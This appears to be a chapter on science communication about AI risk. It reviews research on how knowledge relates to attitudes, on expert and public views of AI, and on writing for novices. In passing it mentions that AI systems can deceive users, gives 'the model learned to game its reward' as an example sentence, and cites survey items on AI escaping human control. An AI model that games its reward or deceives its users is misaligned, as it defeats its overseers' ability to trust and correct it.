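### How closely attitudes follow knowledge

Many critics of the deficit model also rejected surveys, which they saw as the model's natural tool. Bauer and colleagues call this a fallacy, because survey results can contradict the model as easily as support it.

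In the largest early test, *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues obtained the original data from 193 nationally representative surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. In each survey, they estimated how closely attitudes followed quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education. They then combined the 499 estimates.

On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge were 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The figure varied with what the quiz covered and what the attitude was about. The table shows the model's estimates for several combinations.

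| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Association |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | GM food | 0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 |
| General science | Science as a solution to environmental problems | −0.03 |

Even a correlation of 0.14 is small. If scores and attitudes follow a bell curve, someone who scored better than 84% of the population will have a more favourable attitude than someone with an average score about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Knowledge accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in attitudes. Crude quizzes make the correlation look weaker than it is, so the true figure is probably higher, but even if it were twice as large, knowledge would account for less than a tenth of the variation.

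Those numbers rule out ignorance as the main source of doubt, but they don't show that knowledge has no influence. Allum and colleagues call the link "shallow but broad" because it appeared in nearly every country and didn't change over the 15 years. When they added 200 imaginary results of zero to allow for studies they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05.

Knowledge of the specific subject predicted attitudes better than general science knowledge did. General science scores barely predicted a person's view of GM food, while scores on biology and genetics predicted it slightly better. The slightly negative figure for the environment needn't reflect a failure of understanding. One question was whether science would solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", which a well-informed person could easily doubt.

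*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science tended to be more positive about it in every country except Morocco. The overall association was 0.16 after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences.

The knowledge test in this survey was poor, as the researchers accept. People answered three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, how well they had understood a definition of science they had just heard, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. The attitude questions were about the benefits of science in general, so the results provide little evidence about attitudes to any particular technology.

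Neither study can show that knowledge causes approval. People who like science may learn more about it, and a good teacher may help people both understand science and like it. Allum and colleagues deliberately avoided a causal explanation.

### Knowledge of science and knowledge of institutions

Wynne's study of farmers suggests that the quizzes missed a relevant kind of knowledge, because what the farmers knew about Sellafield influenced them more than any textbook fact. In 2004, Sturgis and Allum tried to test this idea and the deficit model together, using a 1996 British survey that measured both scientific and political knowledge. Both kinds were related to attitudes, and the effect of scientific knowledge depended on how much a person knew about politics. Sturgis and Allum therefore argued that knowledge is an important influence on attitudes, but rejected the simple version of the deficit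 model.

*Attitudes to biotechnology* instead estimates what public opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people do now. Researchers first estimate how knowledge relates to opinion among people of each social background, then predict each person's opinion as if they had a top knowledge score. The method assumes that people who learned more would think like similar people who already know more. Knowledge again mattered, but its effect depended on the particular use of biotechnology and the person's social position.

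An average can also hide people whose attitudes move in opposite directions. Allum and colleagues cite earlier British research that found highly knowledgeable people among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of agricultural biotechnology. Knowledge may make people's attitudes firmer without making them more favourable.

### Climate change and worldview

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found this kind of split in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They tested about 1,500 US adults on scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked them to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. High scorers were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers. They should have been more worried if concern came from understanding.

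The researchers had also measured worldview. Some participants favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation, while others favoured equality and collective responsibility. The first group worried less about climate change, and its members with higher test scores worried even less. In the second group, people with higher scores worried slightly more. The two groups therefore differed most among the people who did best on the tests.

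Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so it makes sense for people to hold their group's view. Those who are good at reasoning are better at finding arguments for that view. A less cynical explanation is that people who follow public affairs closely may know better what the sources they trust are saying, and the two groups trust different sources.

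The results from Kahan and colleagues rule out the assumption that people who reject a warning must be unable to understand it. But the survey measured people only once, so it can't show that learning science polarizes people. It also isn't evidence of a crossover, because the researchers didn't send participants any messages.

Whether AI risk could divide people in the same way depends largely on whether political groups adopt opposing positions on it. Complexity alone doesn't make a technology controversial. Few people base their views of most medical devices on their politics, for example.

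### Opponents of GM food who think they know the most

Evidence on GM food seems, at first, to fit the deficit model better. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked representative samples how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false test on science and genetics. People with more extreme opposition tended to score lower on the test but rate their own understanding higher.

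The pattern appeared in the United States, France and Germany, and also in attitudes to gene therapy. It didn't appear for climate change, where political identity has more influence. The link between lack of knowledge and opposition can therefore be much weaker on one subject than on another.

If the people most strongly opposed to a technology know the least about it, they have the most to learn. But they are also the least likely to think they need teaching, so a leaflet titled "What is genetic modification?" may not attract them. The first step may be to help them notice what they don't know, for instance by asking them to explain how the technology works before explaining it to them.

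Someone can score badly on questions about genetics and still have a sound objection to GM food, such as the market power of seed companies. Those questions would not detect that objection. The study is also correlational, so strong feelings may have made people feel well informed, rather than false confidence causing the strong feelings.

### A short explanation of global warming

*Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016) reports seven experiments testing whether explaining global warming to people changes their attitudes. Ranney and Clark found that almost no Americans could describe how global warming works, including people who firmly believed in it.

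The mechanism of global warming takes only a few sentences to explain. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth's surface. The surface gives off that energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb much more readily than sunlight. Energy therefore leaves the planet more slowly, and adding more of these gases makes the planet warmer.

In several experiments, participants who read or heard an explanation like this understood the mechanism better afterwards, and part of the gain lasted. Both conservatives and liberals also became more willing to accept that global warming is happening, and the researchers found no sign that the explanation polarized them.

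These results don't necessarily contradict those of Kahan and colleagues, because the studies measured different kinds of knowledge. Kahan and colleagues tested general science, and a person can know that electrons are smaller than atoms without knowing why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If almost nobody knows that mechanism, a survey can't show how knowing it would affect attitudes.

The same could apply to AI. General knowledge of computing might have little effect on people's views, while one specific fact might have more, for example that nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line.

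Ranney and Clark's results support only limited conclusions. Many of their participants were students, and people can accept that the planet is warming without supporting a tax on fuel. In another of the experiments, misleading statistics made people less accepting of climate change, so bad information can evidently change minds too. Someone who warns about AI by explaining it will have to compete with others who explain it badly or select their facts.

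### Telling people what experts agree on

A quicker approach is to skip the mechanism and tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) call the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief". In their account, people who learn of the agreement correct their estimate of how many scientists share this view. That makes them more convinced that humans are warming the planet and more worried about it, which makes them more supportive of action.

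Kahan reanalysed their data and disputed the later steps. He argued that people who saw the message raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but that their own beliefs and support for action didn't differ significantly from those of people who hadn't seen it. His theory predicts that people will discount experts who contradict their group.

A much larger experiment gave each side some support. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested consensus messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The standard message substantially corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement, by 0.47 standard deviations. But it changed their own beliefs about climate change by about 0.1 at most and their worry by about 0.05, and it didn't directly increase support for public action.

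The messages worked better on people who started with less accurate estimates, including people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists. That counts against the fear that such messages will backfire among sceptics. It also fits the ordinary explanation that people learn more from a fact they didn't already know.

Reporting expert consensus is harder for AI because experts don't agree about all of the risks. They agree that AI systems can produce false statements, but they disagree about the probability of human extinction. Claiming near-unanimity on extinction would be untrue, and "many experts are worried" is a weaker claim that leaves readers wondering about the other experts.

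### Understanding without agreement

The gap between 0.47 and 0.05 is the best reason to keep explaining even though attitudes barely move. People can learn exactly what a message says and feel much the same afterwards. That is a failure only if the communicator wanted to raise concern or prompt action rather than help people make an informed judgment.

Communicators who reject the deficit model should stop treating opposition as proof of ignorance, and should ask what else people object to and whom they trust. They shouldn't expect clearer leaflets to resolve disagreements about values or about a company's record. Leaflets should still be clear, because people who don't know that an AI system can deceive its users can't take that into account, whether or not knowing it would change their minds.

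If understanding is worth having for its own sake, it also matters who gets it. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that when the media give a subject more coverage, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status, so the gap between them grows. Their evidence included polls from 1949 to 1965, in which the belief that humans would reach the moon grew faster among people with more education.

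They suggested several reasons. Educated people tend to read more easily and already know things that help them make sense of a new report. They are also more likely to have friends who discuss such subjects, and to seek out the news.

Under the hypothesis, less educated people can learn from a campaign and still fall further behind. Suppose a campaign about AI raises informed readers' quiz scores from 60 to 80 and novices' scores from 20 to 30. The gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50, but reporting only the overall average would hide that.

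Knowledge gaps don't always widen. The same three researchers later found smaller gaps on local issues that had caused conflict, presumably because everyone in town was talking about them. A simple message can also narrow the gap, because readers who already know that a chatbot can make things up learn nothing from hearing it again, and novices can catch up.

That may be why the consensus messages most helped people whose beliefs had been least accurate. A single number requires almost no background, whereas an explanation of how a model learns may be easier for readers who already know what training data is. A uniform message about AI could therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on how much knowledge it assumes. Communicators can find out which only by testing the message separately on novices and informed readers.

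## Whether people who know more about AI worry more about it

In the survey research that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed, people who knew more about AI were often more optimistic about it, but could also be more worried about certain risks or uses.

Whether people who know more about AI worry more about it depends on what counts as knowledge. Researchers have compared people by education, how often they use AI, test scores and whether they work on AI professionally, and the results are inconsistent.

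### Education

Americans with degrees are no more or less likely than others to think AI is dangerous. Eom and colleagues asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society on five-point scales and asked whether they supported funding for AI research.

| | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| See high risk to society (top two ratings) | 48.3% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
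| See high benefit to society (top two ratings) | 20.8% | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Support federal funding of AI research | 35.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% |
| Support industry funding of AI research | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% |

Support for federal funding rises by 19 points with education while perceived risk stays flat, so differences in perceived risk can't explain why graduates are more supportive. Graduates do expect somewhat more benefit, and they may also be more willing to fund research of any kind. Someone who worries about AI could also want more research on making it safe, without contradiction.

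Age made more difference than education. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% gave high risk ratings, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. But the age pattern depends on the question. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, surveyed about 5,600 US adults and found that the oldest were the most likely to agree with statements about AI's dangers. Women, Democrats and people with lower incomes also worried more. Elsey and Moss did not single out education as a characteristic linked to worry.

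People with more education tend to trust AI more. In Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, 60% of people with graduate degrees had at least a fair amount of confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 47% of all respondents. On a test of eight statements about AI, 29% of those with graduate degrees scored high, compared with 20% of those without a college degree.

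The results don't show that knowing about AI makes people trust it. The researchers reported trust and knowledge separately for each level of education, but didn't report whether the people who scored high on knowledge were the ones who trusted AI. Among people with graduate degrees, 60% trusted AI and only 29% scored high, so more than half of those who trusted it had medium or low scores.

### Using AI

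How often people use AI predicts their overall opinion of it much better than their education does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users "many times" or almost every day. Most questions were about AI's effects over the next ten years.

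| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the US overall | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

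Heavy users were far less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. The groups differed more over benefits. In an earlier round of the survey, in February and March, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected AI to help medical research. Heavy users may therefore be less pessimistic overall because they expect larger benefits along with many of the same harms.

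They also mostly wanted more regulation. The eight-point gap on that question could be chance, because the sample included only 253 non-users. A campaigner who assumed that enthusiastic users oppose regulation would be wrong about most of them. Worry about jobs is similarly widespread. Anthropic's first Public Record survey (2026), of nearly 52,000 Americans, found that job loss was the most common fear in every state.

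These findings don't show how knowledge of AI affects worry, because people who use AI don't necessarily know more about it. Regular users did no better than anyone else on the Searchlight question about how a chatbot produces its answers.

This also doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. Trying a chatbot may reveal benefits that people hadn't expected, but people who already dislike AI may avoid it, and some jobs both require AI and make it look useful. Age doesn't explain the gap, because fewer young adults than over-65s were non-users (15% against 34%), yet more of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country (47% against 30%).

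Annenberg's two survey rounds offer weak evidence that people's opinions of AI affect their use of it. Most respondents took part in both rounds, between which the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. The share who were negative about AI's effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, but barely changed among the public as a whole. This pattern would result if people who had soured on AI stopped using it, moving from one group to the other. However, the shifts are small enough to be due to chance, and the published tables don't track individuals between groups.

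Over those four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users of AI. People reported having heard roughly as much about AI as before.

### Scores on tests of AI knowledge

In most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it. Most people expect the reverse. Between 64% and 74% of each of four groups surveyed predicted that people who know more would be keener, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

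AI literacy was measured with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. In one study, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and then said how they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. The options ranged from not using it at all to submitting its work unchanged. Students with lower scores were more willing to use it.

Another study measured knowledge of AI separately from use of it. Among 401 people recruited online, those who scored lower on knowledge had used AI tools more often in the previous six months, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology.

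In the study most relevant to risk messages, 1,000 people answered questions about four fears, including that AI would turn against humans and that it would make them obsolete. People who scored low on AI knowledge were more afraid than high scorers and thought AI was less capable, but they were also slightly more receptive to AI products. People can evidently fear AI and still be willing to use it, so communicators can't assume that someone who is enthusiastic about a chatbot isn't worried.

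Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. When AI writes a funny story, someone who doesn't know about training data may think it needs a sense of humour to do so. This inspires awe, which makes the person want to use AI. Someone who knows that the system works from patterns in data is less amazed. In the researchers' surveys, low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity.

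If the explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In a further study, 1,006 people considered either tasks associated with distinctly human attributes or tasks associated with attributes that humans and AI share. Low scorers were more receptive to AI for the first kind, but the pattern reversed for the second.

The researchers varied the tasks but didn't teach anyone about AI. They suggest that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, but this remains a guess until someone teaches people about AI and measures their attitudes afterwards.

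Careless answering could also produce some of these results. People who click at random score badly on a test and land near the middle of every opinion scale. They will therefore look unusually fond of AI on tasks where most attentive people strongly prefer a human, and unusually wary of it where most prefer AI, which could explain even the reversal. The researchers did use attention checks, and the student result held when they excluded the 42% who had failed one, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the results.

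Test scores were only weakly linked to fear. A typical difference in scores (one standard deviation, or about 2.3 questions) went with a difference of 0.2 points on the seven-point fear scale. Scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in fear.

Findings also differ between studies. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as more risky, and another by Novozhilova and colleagues in which familiarity with AI and technological competence were associated with more trust. Part of the conflict may come from the questions asked, since someone who has read about biased hiring software can rate AI as risky without fearing that it will turn against humanity.

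### AI researchers and the German public

Brauner and colleagues also ran their own comparison, *Charting the AI perception gap* (*AI & Society*, April 2026). They surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, and rated each development's likelihood, its risk to them personally, its benefit, and how good or bad it would be overall, on scales from −100 to 100.

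On average, the researchers saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). Their overall assessment was still slightly negative (−4, against −20 for the public). The averages hide large differences between statements.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: researchers | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: researchers | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
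| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

The researchers were much less worried than the public about self-driving cars, but saw more risk in AI that divides society or knows everything about them. This mix of general optimism and sharper concern about particular uses fits the review by Dreksler and colleagues.

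The researchers thought loss of control was unlikely and the public thought it was fairly likely, but both groups thought it would be about equally bad, with overall ratings of −51 and −46. The risk ratings for the destruction of humanity are harder to interpret, since nothing could be a greater personal risk. Scores of 31 and 42 make sense only if people were partly judging how likely it was.

The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. Perceived benefit predicted the overall verdict about twice as strongly as perceived risk among the public, and about three times as strongly among the researchers. An expert and a layperson who see the same danger may therefore still disagree about whether a development is worth having.

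The differences between the groups were generally small compared with the differences within them. The researchers recruited their experts partly through their own contacts and required only basic knowledge and more than a year's experience. Of the 119 people recruited as experts, 62 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being "well-informed" rather than as experts.

*When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) summarises a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic than the public in nearly every area, with a gap of 30 percentage points on jobs. The gaps were narrow in areas tied to trust and social cohesion, where neither group was optimistic.

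### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A newer comparison suggests that insiders and the public differ mainly in how they expect AI to develop. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked mostly the same questions of US adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

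Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The groups also differed in their experience of AI at work. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. According to PyTorchKR, Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains the gap more than any difference in economic theory does. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

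These questions measure expectations, which can lead to hope or fear. Someone who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries may be thinking about cures for cancer. But expectations matter for warnings about losing control of AI, because a reader who doubts that AI will ever be that capable has little reason to worry about controlling it. Explaining what today's systems do probably wouldn't remove that doubt, since the public already sees current AI much as the staff do. A communicator would have to argue about how fast AI will progress.

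Staff at AI companies are unusual experts. They work with the technology all day and may see changes before other people do. They also work for businesses whose success depends on rapid progress, and people who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to apply to work there.

### Experts as an answer key

Experts disagree about the largest risks, so the "expert view" depends on whom researchers ask. A communicator therefore can't treat every gap between expert and public opinion as an error to correct.

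The academics in the German study rated the likelihood of AI becoming more intelligent than humans within ten years at −6 on average, close to the middle of the scale. They considered the destruction of humanity very unlikely. But Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2016 survey by Müller and Bostrom that found substantial concern among AI experts about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Most of Anthropic's staff also expect AI to have top-level scientific abilities by 2030. The questions and years differed between these surveys, so they can't show exactly how far the experts disagree, but they don't establish a single level of concern that the public ought to match.

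Expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Brauner and colleagues warn against relying too much on their likelihood ratings, because earlier research found that experts predict only slightly better than other people. For example, in their data, collected before the end of 2024, the public considered it much more likely than the researchers did (44 against 19) that AI would independently write scientific articles within ten years. Two years later, AI systems can already draft whole papers, so the public seems to have been closer to the truth.

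A layperson who worries more than the average AI researcher may be misinformed, value AI's benefits less, or be right. Testing what the person knows about AI would help determine only whether they are misinformed.

### Guessing a reader's concern

Guessing that each person in the Annenberg survey did not expect AI to have a negative effect on the country would be right about 61% of the time. Knowing how often each person used AI would change the guess only for non-users and would raise the success rate to between 62% and 63%. Frequency of use is the strongest predictor among the public surveys here, but it is not a measure of knowledge. Education doesn't help predict who sees high risk, and test scores help very little.

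Knowledge of AI predicts concern about it too weakly to be used to decide how alarming or reassuring a message should be. Someone writing a plain version for novices shouldn't assume that they are frightened and need calming, or complacent and need a shock, because any large group of novices will include both kinds of people. The same applies to someone writing a technical version for informed readers.

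Professional expertise may be a better guide to which claim a warning needs to defend. The researchers in the German study already thought that losing control of AI would be bad, but doubted that it would happen within ten years. A warning for readers like them would need to focus on evidence about how likely it is. The German public already thought it fairly likely, so more argument on that point might add little to their concern.

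## How prior knowledge changes what an explanation conveys

Knowledge of AI is a poor predictor of how worried people are, but it more directly affects what they take from an explanation. Someone who trains language models will read "The model learned to game its reward" as an ordinary report, while other readers may think it means a computer has become good at video games. If readers misunderstand a warning, it can't inform their judgment, and any concern it causes will be about the wrong thing.

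### Why experts misjudge their readers

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law's *BRAIN LESSONS*, listeners identified 3 of the 120 songs, although the tappers had predicted they would identify half. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and forgot that the listeners couldn't.

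People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Newton's task exaggerates the problem, because a rhythm without a melody is hard for anyone to recognise, but *Political polarization* lists examples from ordinary work. Doctors overestimate what their patients know about medicine, and safety inspectors assume site supervisors already know best practices when they don't.

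In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) examined how people's estimates of what others know change as they themselves learn. In their first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying.

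By the third round the students knew many more of the answers, but their average estimate was further from the truth, and they had become worse at telling which questions other people would find hard. Both changes were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

The second change is harder for a writer to correct. A writer who only overestimates what readers know could compensate by explaining everything a little more, but one who can't tell which parts are hard will explain the wrong ones. An AI researcher might define "neural network" but leave "training" unexplained because it looks like an everyday word.

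Tullis and Feder found that experts make this mistake because they lose a useful clue, not because they rely too much on their own experience. When people first see a question, their own difficulty with it helps them judge how hard others will find it. Once they know all the answers, every question feels easy, so their own difficulty no longer helps. In another experiment, the researchers got participants to rely less on their own knowledge, but the estimates didn't improve. Earlier studies that they cite found that warning people about the curse of knowledge or telling them to take the other person's perspective doesn't help.

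Judging whether people know a trivia answer is simpler than judging whether they can follow an argument, so the size of the effect may be different for arguments. But if experts have lost the clues they would need to judge what novices understand, an AI researcher can't solve the problem by trying harder to imagine a novice, and would do better to show the draft to a few.

Writers overestimate how clearly their intentions come across. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which people read about a speaker who made an ambiguous remark. Participants who had private information suggesting sarcasm were more likely to think the listener would notice it. Researchers who write that a model "wants" something may make the same mistake, knowing that the word is shorthand and assuming that readers will know too.

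### Too many steps at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a related argument in two 2007 blog posts. People who work on AI risk still commonly use the phrase "inferential distance" for the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to show.

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to expect listeners to need only a short chain of reasoning to get from what they already know to what the speaker is claiming. Hunter-gatherers lived in small bands and shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they should drink water. Modern specialists may be many steps away from their listeners and still talk as if they were one step away. The listener then hears a claim with no visible support and thinks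 the speaker is a fool, while the speaker thinks the listener is being stubborn.

The second post, *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, describes an eminent scientist who wrote about his field at a much lower level than usual, hoping to help reporters and academics in other fields. The paper became one of his most popular among specialists in his own field.

Yudkowsky's practical advice is to start further back than seems necessary. The studies of the curse of knowledge support this better than the evolutionary explanation, which is speculation, or the story of the scientist, which is a single anecdote. Arithmetic supports it too. If an argument has five steps, each depending on the one before, and 80% of the readers who reach each step can follow it, only about 33% of readers will get to the end.

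The idea of losing control of an AI system is several steps of reasoning away from common knowledge, so a writer who wants more readers to understand it has to remove steps or make each one easier.

### Unfamiliar words

Technical terms are the most obvious obstacle, and writers usually deal with them by adding definitions. Shulman, Dixon and colleagues tested this approach in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). They had 650 adults read short paragraphs online about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D printing of living tissue. Some people read that a surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while others read that its programming made its movements more precise and less shaky.

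Half of the people who read the text with jargon could hover over difficult terms to see definitions. The definitions made little difference, and both groups found the text harder to process than people who read it without jargon. People who found it harder to process also tended to be less interested in science and less likely to see themselves as someone who understands it.

The definitions used the same wording as the plain paragraphs, so wording that didn't help when it defined the jargon worked well when it replaced the jargon.

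The researchers asked people how easy the text felt and how they saw themselves, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much of it they understood. Readers also had to make an effort to see each definition, so an explanation inside the sentence, as *Meta Alignment Communication Guide* recommends, might work better. The safest course is to leave out any term that the rest of the text doesn't need.

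*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019) reported that when jargon made a text harder to read, people saw the technologies it described as riskier and were more resistant to persuasion. This added wariness would be a poor result for a campaigner, because it came from the difficulty of the text, and readers would have no better idea of what the danger was or what to do about it.

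Familiar words can mislead as well. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how ordinary people explain chatbots to themselves. Participants formed their theories by using chatbots, comparing them with familiar objects, and interpreting terms such as "machine learning". AI researchers also use "goal", "reward" and "training" in special senses, but readers who know the everyday meanings have no reason to look them up.

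### When extra guidance gets in the way

Research on teaching suggests that extra explanation can hinder people who already know the material, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. A single version with plain wording and extra explanation may therefore not suit everyone.

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes this effect to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. Novices quickly run out of room unless a teacher organises the material for them. Experts have room to spare because structures in their long-term memory bundle many items into one. But when they read an explanation of something they already know, they have to match it with their own understanding, which takes up attention they could have given to something new.

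Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller showed the pattern in 1998 with trainees learning about electrical wiring. Beginners learned more from diagrams with built-in written explanations. As the trainees gained experience, they began to do better with the diagrams alone.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 learners. People with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support, by 0.428 standard deviations.

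These are medium-sized effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a novice who gets the guidance will outscore one who doesn't about 64 times in 100, but an advanced learner who doesn't get it will outscore one who does about 62 times in 100.

This is a real crossover. By the formula for the gain from tailoring, if 40% of the audience were advanced, giving them a low-support version would raise the average result by about 0.17 standard deviations compared with giving everyone high support. If 5% were advanced, the gain would be about 0.02, which is too small to justify much work.

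Even those figures are probably too high for a public warning. Participants in teaching experiments generally have to work through all the material they are given, but an informed reader of a web page can skip a paragraph. The effect was also stronger in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and a warning about AI is arguably closer to a newspaper article than to a lesson in circuit design.

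The effect also depends on a narrow kind of expertise, which Kalyuga defines as the ability to perform fluently on a specific class of tasks. Kalyuga notes that by this definition even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. A software engineer who has never read about how AI training goes wrong would count as a novice on that subject, so sorting readers by profession could put many of them in the wrong group. Learning & the Brain also points out that there is no exact line between low and high knowledge.

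In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues combined 8,776 results and found that, on average, how much people already knew barely predicted how much more they learned. The relationship varied widely between studies, which fits the idea that prior knowledge helps learning with some materials and hinders it with others.

None of the research supports giving informed readers harder vocabulary. "Low support" means less guidance, so a second version of a warning for these readers would naturally be shorter and leave out the basics. Experts may find an unnecessary introduction tiresome, but plain wording gives them little trouble, which may be why specialists liked the simple paper in Yudkowsky's anecdote.

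### Finding out what readers need

Writers have to decide which basics to include. *Risk Communication* (Morgan et al., 2002) describes a method for this, in which writers compare how experts and other people understand a hazard, then concentrate on the differences that could lead to a bad decision.

The first step is to diagram the causes and effects that experts know about, including where people could intervene. For a warning about AI, the diagram might run from what developers reward in training to what the system learns, what it can access, how well people check it, and what harm could follow.

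Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the trained model as only one part of the product that people use. The company behind the product adds instructions, filters, stored information and tools such as web search, so two products can behave very differently even if they contain the same model.

Next, researchers interview ordinary people. They begin with an open request, such as "tell me about radon", and follow up on whatever the person mentions, to avoid suggesting ideas. Morgan and colleagues found that 20 to 30 interviews usually turn up most of the common beliefs.

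Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, used similar interviews to study privacy. They asked 21 people to go through most of a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then think aloud as they drew where their information went. The drawings showed four ways of understanding the chatbot's role, including one in which the chatbot simply represented the company that made it.

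People had simpler mental pictures of ChatGPT, which passed the hotel booking to another company, than of Gemini, which used Google's own service. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, although people generally trust a company's own services more than an outsider's. A researcher who wrote a multiple-choice survey without interviewing people first would probably not have thought to ask about this.

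The third step is a survey that asks a larger sample about the beliefs from the interviews, to measure how common each one is. In the fourth step, the writers produce a draft. They look for missing or mistaken beliefs that would change what a reader decides to do, rather than trying to teach the whole expert map.

One example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It decays within days, so a house becomes safer once the owner stops more gas from building up. Many people in the interviews thought that radon would contaminate a house permanently. Someone who believes this may see no point in testing, since a bad result would only mean that their house was ruined. An early brochure from the US Environmental Protection Agency didn't address this misconception.

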